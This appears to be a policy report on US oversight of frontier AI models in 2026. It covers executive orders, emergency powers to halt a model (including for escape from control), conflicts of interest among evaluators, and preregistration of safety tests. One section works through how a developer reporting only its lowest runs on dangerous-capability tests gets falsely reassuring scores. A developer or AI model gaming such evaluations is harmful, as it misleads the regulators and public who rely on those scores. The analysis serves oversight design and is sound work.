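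Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, publicly compared the plan to the FDA. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, the White House chief of staff then played down the remark within the administration. By the time a draft leaked in May, the plan was voluntary. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would test them in secret.

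Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it that day. He told reporters that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to him in the preceding hours.

In an opinion piece, Görgen objects that even the draft had little in common with the FDA. Congress created the FDA, which consults the public on its rules and publishes its evaluations. Companies can challenge its decisions in court. An intelligence agency works in secret by default, and its job is to protect the country rather than the product's users. The objection is sound, though some secrecy is unavoidable when a test reveals how to break into a bank.

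Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The agencies would use a secret benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. Participating developers would give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" got it, and would choose those partners together with officials. The order set no criteria for choosing them, and it ruled out any reading that would create a mandatory license.

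AI companies welcomed the order. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that they had wanted a 14-day window, and that Altman said the result "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, called the order a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

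Ten days later, the government blocked one. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic suspended both. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

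The legal basis was doubtful. Export law governs the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it a strained fit for a model that people use over the internet. The government could have tried to list the models themselves as controlled items, but it had rescinded the rule for doing so in May 2025.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could release the model broadly.

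The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events effectively turned a voluntary review into a license. The Center, a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, also concludes that the order had produced involuntary preapproval. Two of the largest developers did restrict models because officials wanted them to, so the description seems fair for that summer. We can only guess whether the government would have punished OpenAI for refusing.

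This was still not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. The government had found a way to block releases, but it hadn't told developers what evidence they would need for approval. A veto does little to encourage better testing when developers don't know what standard they have to meet.

The agencies met their August 1 deadline for designing the review. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished in September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported the same on October 13.

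By then, the administration had moved toward self-governance with outside auditors. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to receive the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

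CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. If they do, the auditors will start a year before Illinois requires any, though the companies can still largely set the terms themselves.

### Politics and the Constitution

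The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in the spring that any regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. The suspension of Fable in June lends that warning some support. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was suing over the label. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials suspended Fable because it was dangerous or partly because of who made it.

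Yet the government did this without an approval law, using a statute written for another purpose, with no clear test and no procedure suited to the case. A well-drafted law could both grant this power and limit it, by requiring the government to give written reasons and letting companies challenge its decisions quickly in court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass one for that reason.

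An approval law would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. If judges treat a model's software or outputs as speech, the First Amendment would require clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. That would reverse the burden of proof in drug law, where the company must show that its drug is safe and effective, and the FDA can refuse approval because the evidence is too weak.

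### Powers to halt a model

The leading proposals in Congress would let developers release models without approval and give the government a way to stop them in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains one version. Anthropic has circulated another, which Politico revealed in October and CNA describes in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

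| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the risk | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from control |
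| When a court gets involved | After a final order | Before any suspension |

Both require the danger to be imminent and would bar other parts of the government from halting a model on their own. The House bill's bar covers only actions taken because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials who wanted to repeat the June suspension might still be able to by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign spies.

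Under the House bill, a provisional order from the Secretary of Commerce would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and rule. Courts could not review the order during that time, except on constitutional claims, so a developer could lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence.

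A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Orders could cover development and internal use as well as sales, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to ten years.

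Anthropic's draft would protect developers better against a hostile administration, an understandable aim given what happened to the company in June. It would also require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model that might be escaping. Judges can rule within hours when they have to, but the evidence would be technical and the developer would hold most of it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A short suspension by the Secretary, followed within days by a judge's ruling, would address most of the concerns on both sides.

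Under either proposal, the government would have to show that disaster is close, whereas an FDA reviewer can reject a drug because one trial was badly designed. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to the drug model. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and they could not release a model without complying with the program. The department would also draw up a plan for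 permanent oversight.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

An approval system would need far more expert staff than the government has now. The FDA employs thousands of people to review drugs. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the federal center for testing AI models had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

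## Does declaring a conflict of interest make test results more trustworthy?

A conflict of interest is a financial or career stake that could bias whoever produces or reviews a result, such as a tester's shares in the company whose model is being tested. Declaring one takes a sentence, while an approval system for AI models would need a new law and a large expert staff.

Declaring a conflict could help if readers then treat the result with more caution, or if people avoid conflicts they would be embarrassed to declare. It could also backfire, because someone who has warned readers about a bias may feel free to indulge it. Researchers in medicine and psychology have found some evidence for all of these effects. Which effect is strongest seems to depend on whether people could have avoided the conflict.

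### How much funding matters in medicine

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and co-authors, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated the evidence for the second figure as low quality.

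The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A reader who used the usual quality checklist would therefore have missed whatever was producing the favorable results. Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies may sponsor trials they expect to succeed. They may also pick a weak drug for comparison, which such a checklist doesn't catch.

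The pattern also appears in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are more likely to be successes, so both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general.

### Do readers take the warning into account?

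For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues wrote 27 summaries of trials of imaginary drugs. They varied how rigorous each trial was and which funder the summary mentioned: none, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 of the 503 American internists they approached took part. Each read three summaries.

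The doctors took funding into account. In the main results, as quoted by Science-Based Medicine, naming a company as the funder lowered the odds that a doctor would consider the trial highly rigorous by 37%, and the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug by 32%, compared with naming no funder. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

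However, they marked down rigorous company-funded trials as well as careless ones, though they still trusted rigorous trials more overall. If readers of AI safety tests behaved the same way, a declaration would make them more suspicious without helping them tell which tests deserved suspicion.

Two later experiments found little sign of even this blunt discount. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one real company-funded trial. Naming the funder raised doctors' confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and naming both the funder and the authors' conflicts lowered it by 0.4. Either difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect.

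Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, ran a similar study in which 395 Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of a summary about an imaginary antipsychotic. The average score was 4.64 out of 10 with a funding disclosure and 4.76 without. Yet when asked whether a drug company can influence study results, the same psychiatrists gave an average agreement of 8 out of 10. They knew about the problem in general but did not apply that knowledge to the summary they read.

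The results may differ because the American doctors saw all three kinds of funding statement side by side, while the French and Dutch doctors each read a single summary. Someone reading a system card is in the same position as the French and Dutch doctors, with one developer's account of one model and nothing to compare it with.

### Can a declaration make people more biased?

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005). They asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar and paid them for accuracy. Advisers, who had better information, suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and half of the volunteers they advised learned about this incentive.

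Advisers exaggerated more when their partners knew about the conflict. These partners discounted the advice, but not enough, so they earned less than partners who didn't know about the conflict. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports the same pattern in a later experiment with house prices.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may lead advisers to give more biased advice for two reasons. Some may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice. Others may feel morally entitled to be biased because they have given fair warning. In a follow-up study, participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first.

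*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) measured how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice, using a grid of 900 dots, 409 of them filled. Advisers knew how many were filled, while their partners could see only nine dots. An adviser earned $5 if the partner guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. The average advice was 29 dots too high when the conflict stayed secret and 92 too high when advisers had to reveal it. Partners who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but still made worse estimates.

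A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In another experiment that Loewenstein and his co-authors describe, advisers gained if the people they advised chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse one, 52% of people took it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% took it if the adviser had declared it. They felt that refusing would be like accusing the adviser of corruption. The effect shrank when an outside source told them about the conflict privately, or when they could choose in private. An official or evaluator who works with a developer's staff every month might feel similar pressure, though a stranger reading a system card would not.

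These experiments are small games between strangers, and others have had more encouraging results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those others often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect, which might have restrained them, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse. They also concluded that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is a doubtful safeguard in AI testing, because an evaluator's client is often the developer rather than the public.

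### When people can refuse the conflict

Sah and Loewenstein then made one change, letting advisers choose between a conflicted payment and one that rewarded accurate advice. Of the advisers whose choice would stay secret, 63% took the conflicted payment, compared with 33% of those who would have to disclose it. Advice was on average 62 dots too high in the secret group and 8 too high in the disclosure group, whose partners were more than twice as likely to get the answer right (35% against 14%).

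Most advisers who turned down the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons. Those who accepted it and had to disclose it did not give significantly worse advice than those who accepted it and did not disclose it, so the licensing effect seemed to disappear. Advisers may feel less entitled to give biased advice when they have chosen the conflict themselves.

In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni, 39% accepted the conflict of interest when it would stay secret, 23% when disclosure was optional and 16% when it was compulsory. Optional disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure partly because partners learned when an adviser had declined to disclose. Readers of an ordinary report are much more likely to miss that a disclosure is absent.

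Similarly, the US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report many of their payments to doctors each year, so disclosure doesn't depend on the doctors' honesty. The government publishes the reports in a searchable database. A doctor can stay out of it by turning down a consulting fee or a free dinner.

The law's effect on prescribing is harder to measure, because the law took effect nationwide all at once and left no obvious comparison group. Few patients seem to know whether their doctor takes payments, so any benefit probably comes from doctors who would rather not appear in the database, and from the journalists and researchers who search it.

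### Where the conflicts are in AI testing

The largest conflict of interest is that developers test their own models. Everyone who reads a system card already knows this, so declaring it would add almost nothing, and the developer can't avoid it. In the experiments, disclosure did worst under these conditions. Declarations should be more useful from outside evaluators, whose stakes are harder to see and often easier to refuse.

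Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, has several potential conflicts of interest. It has had contracts or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. In October 2026, it received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. We know this because Epoch discloses it, so an evaluator that disclosed nothing could easily look more independent.

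An evaluator can depend on a developer for access even if the developer doesn't pay it. The opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that METR gets computing credits and early access to models from the developers it works with. An evaluator in that position may worry that it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh. Hatheway adds that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, which affects the questions they ask.

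| Stake | Example | What might remove or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer funds the test | OpenAI paid for most of a mathematics benchmark | Independent funding, or the same terms for every developer |
| Shares | Epoch AI holds AI stocks | A ban on holding shares in companies it evaluates |
| Access and computing credits | METR receives both from developers | A legal right of access, and public computing resources |
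| Donors with stakes in developers | Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, gave Epoch $600,000 | A wider mix of donors |
| The next job | Contributors to a policy report moved to Anthropic and OpenAI | A waiting period, or stepping back from the work once job talks begin |

### FrontierMath

The benchmark in the first row is FrontierMath, which Epoch announced in November 2024. It consisted of very hard math problems that Epoch kept unpublished so that models could not have seen them in training. It measures mathematical ability rather than dangerous capabilities, but a developer could have the same relationship with the maker of a biology or hacking test.

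On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, a model that had scored just over 25% on Epoch's benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models from OpenAI and Google had scored less than 2%. That same day, in a new version of its paper, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

A contractor who had worked on the benchmark then complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in the replies. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train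 on them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* added that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also said that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

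A developer with the answers could train a model on them. More subtly, it could run the test repeatedly during development and keep whichever version scored best. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't clearly rule this out. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all, and Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate. But he also said Epoch had not yet verified it. Epoch was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, which would allow a fairer test.

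In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got about 10%, which was lower than the December figure. Crouse (2025) covered the gap in *OpenAI's o3*. The gap is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI may have used a stronger version of the model, more computing power or better supporting software, and the two tests used different sets of problems. Still, anyone who relied on the December figure would have expected too much of the product.

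The disclosure came too late to help in either of the ways a declaration can. Readers had spent weeks treating the benchmark as fully private, and mathematicians who might have refused to write problems for OpenAI did not get the chance.

Epoch has since improved its disclosure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the current results page, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The page also reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the benchmark. Declaring a conflict of interest would not have exposed those faults.

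### The Carnegie report

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's SB 53 raises the question of future employers rather than funding. In their author notes, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose that six of the 18 writers and advisers have changed jobs or affiliations. Cuéllar moved to Anthropic, Ball to OpenAI, Chen to California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ziosi to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Two other writers, Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, joined Coefficient Giving.

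These moves matter because the report advises California on which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how the state should handle incident reports. The answers affect Anthropic and OpenAI, and Chen's new office has to carry some of them out. A writer hoping for a job at a developer might be lenient toward the industry, and one about to join a regulator might favor giving the regulator a larger role.

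Nothing suggests that this happened. For example, the report's call for stronger outside evaluation doesn't obviously favor developers. The report also publishes its reasoning, so readers can judge the argument themselves, which they can't do with a test score whose underlying data is secret.

The disclosure notes are prominent, and they list where each person did the work and where they are now. They omit when anyone began discussing a new job, the fact readers most need, because someone who got an offer after finishing a draft had much less reason to slant it than someone who was interviewing while writing. They also omit who worked on which recommendations.

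### What a useful declaration would contain

Readers would want to know what part a sponsor played in a trial, but funding statements in medical journals can leave this out. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials, mostly of cholesterol drugs called statins. Of the 95 that declared industry funding, only 20 explained what the sponsor had done. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor's role ranged from supplying the drug to analyzing the data or helping to write the article.

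Sponsors often control more of a trial than readers might guess. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) studied 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. Only one had academic authors enter the data without the sponsor or a contractor.

For an AI test, a declaration should therefore cover control as well as money:

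- who paid, roughly how much, and whether the evaluator hopes for more work from them
- who owns the test, and who could see the questions or answers beforehand
- who chose the tests, ran them and analyzed the results, and who could edit or block publication
- which of the people involved hold shares in a developer or have discussed a job with one, with dates
- what the evaluator did to limit the problem, such as reporting a separate score on questions the developer had never seen

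Epoch's paper first described OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath as "support", which would have answered almost none of these questions. Epoch's funding page answers more of them, but it gives amounts only for Epoch's donors, not for Epoch's work with AI companies.

The conflict-of-interest statement should appear next to the score, since few people will look for it elsewhere. Evaluators with nothing to declare should have to write "none", so that a blank stands out. Developers could also publish their own lists of payments to evaluators, as drug companies must for doctors, so that outsiders could check the evaluators' statements against them.

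### When it is better to remove the conflict

Loewenstein and his co-authors think people deserve to know about conflicts, but warn against letting disclosure replace efforts to get rid of them. In one of their experiments, people gave biased advice less weight when they could compare it with unbiased advice. The comparison seemed to help only if people received both pieces of advice together, clearly labeled, and the biased one was obviously biased. In AI, this would mean publishing an independent result alongside the developer's on release day, and readers might still miss a subtle bias.

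Removing a conflict of interest makes most sense when it is easy to avoid and readers can't estimate its effect. For example, an evaluator doesn't need to own AI stocks, and outsiders can't tell how much they influence its judgment. The same is true of exclusive access to a test's answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project pages describe a later benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions, but promises to offer it uniformly and never exclusively. AI companies may still be paying customers, but none can buy an advantage over the others.

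Removing some conflicts would create other problems. Banning anyone with ties to a developer would exclude many of the people who know enough to test a frontier model. Refusing all money from developers could leave evaluators dependent on a few donors, some of whom have stakes in the same companies. A developer will always have an interest in how its own tests turn out, but it can give up some of its freedom to act on that interest, for instance by publicly committing to a set of tests before it sees the results.

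## Does registering tests in advance change what gets reported?

Medical researchers register trials by publicly filing a study's plan and main outcome before the study begins, so anyone can later compare the plan with what they published. California's SB 53 has no equivalent for AI safety tests, so a developer can often choose the tests, settings and passing scores after seeing some results.

Experience in medicine suggests that registration makes selective reporting much easier to catch, but only if someone compares the registered plan with the reported results and can act on a mismatch.

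### How trial registration works

Suppose a company wants to test a blood pressure pill on 400 patients. Before the first patient joins, it creates a record in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. The record describes the drug, the comparison treatment and the planned number of patients. It also includes the primary outcome, which is the result that will decide whether the trial succeeded, and how and when the company will measure it. The outcome needs to be specific, such as "change in systolic blood pressure after 12 weeks", because the company could measure "blood pressure" in several ways and at several times.

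The company also writes an analysis plan, which covers details such as the statistical test it will use and how it will handle data from patients who drop out. In the United States, it need not publish this plan until it posts the results, so the public has a weaker check on the analysis than on the outcome.

The company can change its record during the trial, but the registry keeps every earlier version with its date. If the company moves the main measurement from 12 weeks to 6 after collecting the data, readers can see the change.

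Finally, the company must post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether or not the pill worked. It can get more time if the FDA has not yet approved the pill. This duty matters because journals prefer exciting results, and companies want to publish those that make their products look good. For example, the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine concealed results showing that the drug did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts.

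*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but that most of them, including Phase I drug trials and observational studies, fall outside the requirements of US law. *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, which The Good Men Project reprinted from the science magazine Undark, cites an estimate that the law applies to slightly less than a quarter of clinical trials.

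### How choosing a run changes the result

An example shows why it helps to fix a test in advance. A developer has 50 dangerous tasks, such as hacking exercises, and has promised extra safeguards if its model solves at least 25 of them. The model's true chance of solving each task is 55%, so it solves 27.5 on average and should get the safeguards.

The model will sometimes do worse than its average by luck. The chance that it solves exactly *k* tasks in one run is:

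P(*k*) = C(50, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(50 − *k*)

C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 50. Adding these chances for *k* from 0 to 24 gives 0.197, so if the developer commits to a single run, it has about a 20% chance of getting a falsely reassuring score.

If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that score falls below the threshold of 25 unless all five runs reach it. Each run reaches it with probability 1 − 0.197 = 0.803, so all five do with probability 0.803^5 = 0.334. The chance of a falsely reassuring report is therefore 1 − 0.334, or about 67%.

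| What the developer reports | Chance that the reported score is below 25 |
|---|---|
| One run, fixed in advance | 20% |
| The lowest of two runs | 35% |
| The lowest of five runs | 67% |
| The lowest of ten runs | 89% |
| The average of five runs | 5% |

Every score in the table is genuine, and nobody has to intend to deceive. A team might rerun a test because the first score looked odd, then find good reasons to trust the lower score. The last row shows that extra runs are useful when the developer reports all of them.

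The example assumes that all tasks are equally hard and all attempts are independent. In practice, a model will nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others, so scores from plain reruns would vary less than in the example. But a developer can also choose among model snapshots, prompts, time limits and grading methods, and these choices can change the score much more than luck does.

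Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much a researcher's design choices can change a result. She tested whether language models show anchoring, a human bias in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, the instructions, the questions, the treatment of outliers and other details. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have selected three models from different companies that all showed the bias and presented the result as a solid finding.

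### What prior records have exposed in medicine

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) measured selective reporting in medicine. Drug companies file their trial plans and results with the FDA, so Turner's team could compare what the agency had seen with what journals had published. They covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

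The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the planned main outcome. The companies or their researchers published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only 3 appeared as negative. A doctor who read all the published trials would have thought that 94% of them had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Selective publication also made the drugs look about a third more effective overall than they did in the FDA's data.

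The study shows how extensive selective publication can be and how a prior record can expose it. It doesn't show that registration reduces selective publication, since the FDA already held these plans while it was happening. Researchers couldn't make even this comparison for AI system cards, because nobody outside a developer has a list of the tests it planned.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for an effect of registration itself in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after ClinicalTrials.gov opened, only two (8%) did.

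In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. Without a registered main outcome, some of them might have focused their papers on that measure instead.

The drop is too big to be due to chance, but registration may not explain all of it. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same decades, so each new treatment had less left to improve. Researchers may also have found the most effective drugs first. And 2000 is only a rough dividing line, because leading journals began to require registration in 2005 and Congress passed the main US law in 2007. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would avoid some of these problems, though careful researchers may be more likely to register. The same doubt applies to psychology, where Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to find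 smaller effects and more null results.

The medical evidence also doesn't apply directly to AI, because the incentives are reversed. A drug company hopes for a large effect, so more null results suggest more honest reporting. A developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing, and a low-effort test will produce that result. A registered plan for an AI safety test would therefore have to specify how much effort the testers will make, including the number of attempts, the time allowed and the version of the model, as well as the score that counts.

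#### Switched outcomes

Researchers can register one outcome and report another. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked for this in all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over about six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with its registry entry or its pre-trial protocol.

On average, researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added about five new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. Goldacre's team found problems serious enough to need a correction in 58 of the 67 papers and wrote to the journals about each one. Journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

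All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that call for researchers to disclose such changes. Registration let Goldacre's team catch the switches, but the editors hadn't checked the registry themselves and often resisted when someone else did. An AI registry would have the same problem if developers filed plans that nobody compared with the system card.

### Late and missing results

Many sponsors also fail to post required results on time. DeVito and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of the trials on time and for 64% by the end of the follow-up.

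More recent figures are somewhat better. In April, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of trials that very probably fall under the law had no results in the registry. On March 30, it had sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the improvement may be smaller than the difference between their figures.

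The FDA can fine a sponsor about $10,000 for each day its results are late. Researchers who run a public tracker of overdue trials estimate that the agency could have collected more than $120 billion, but it has never imposed a fine, according to The Good Men Project. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices of noncompliance from 2021 to early 2026. In October, the agency sent two more, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

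Some trial results go unreported because they are unfavorable, as the antidepressant study shows, but this doesn't explain every missing result. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, has accused companies of suppressing unfavorable trials. Yet drug companies, which have the most money at stake, tend to report more reliably than universities and hospitals. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) found that, for French trials completed in 2021, registries had the results of 69% of private-sector trials within three years, compared with only 21% of public-sector ones.

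Neglect therefore probably explains much of the missing reporting. A researcher changes jobs, or a university has nobody assigned to upload the data. Some results missing from the registry are also reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* tracked 1,091 trials and found that 46% had summary results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years.

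If neglect is a large part of the problem, reminders should help, and there is some evidence that they do. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* describes how Europe's drug regulator began emailing investigators whose results were missing. The regulator had no legal power to make them report, but reporting rates rose substantially, even for very old trials.

Reporting deadlines would be easier to enforce with an AI registry. The FDA has to follow up with thousands of sponsors, many of them small, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, and all of them can afford compliance staff. A regulator could call each one on the day a result was due. If a developer still failed to post a result, neglect would be a less convincing excuse.

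### Protocols and checklists for AI tests

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration and argues that they should. It also reports that researchers who have tried preregistration generally recommend it, though some find that it adds stress and lengthens projects.

#### PREP-Eval

The most detailed guide to registering AI tests comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. Two of the ten authors work at the EU's AI Office. The protocol has six phases:

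1. The testers state the purpose of the evaluation, what they will measure and what would count as success.
2. They choose their methods, justify the choice and specify how they will analyze the data.
3. They write a project plan and file everything so far in a time-stamped repository.
4. They run pilot tests, record any changes these lead to and collect the full data.
5. They carry out the planned analysis and look into anything unexpected.
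6. They draw conclusions and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

Testers may file the plan publicly or share it only with a regulator, review board or other trusted party. They may also change it during testing. For example, a developer that found a faulty question halfway through could drop the question, as long as it recorded the change and the reason.

Carro and colleagues found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contained very little about why the developer had chosen its benchmarks or whether it had run others and left them out. Registering tests in advance would address this gap. For example, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon switched between older models for comparison, a choice that a filed plan would have settled beforehand.

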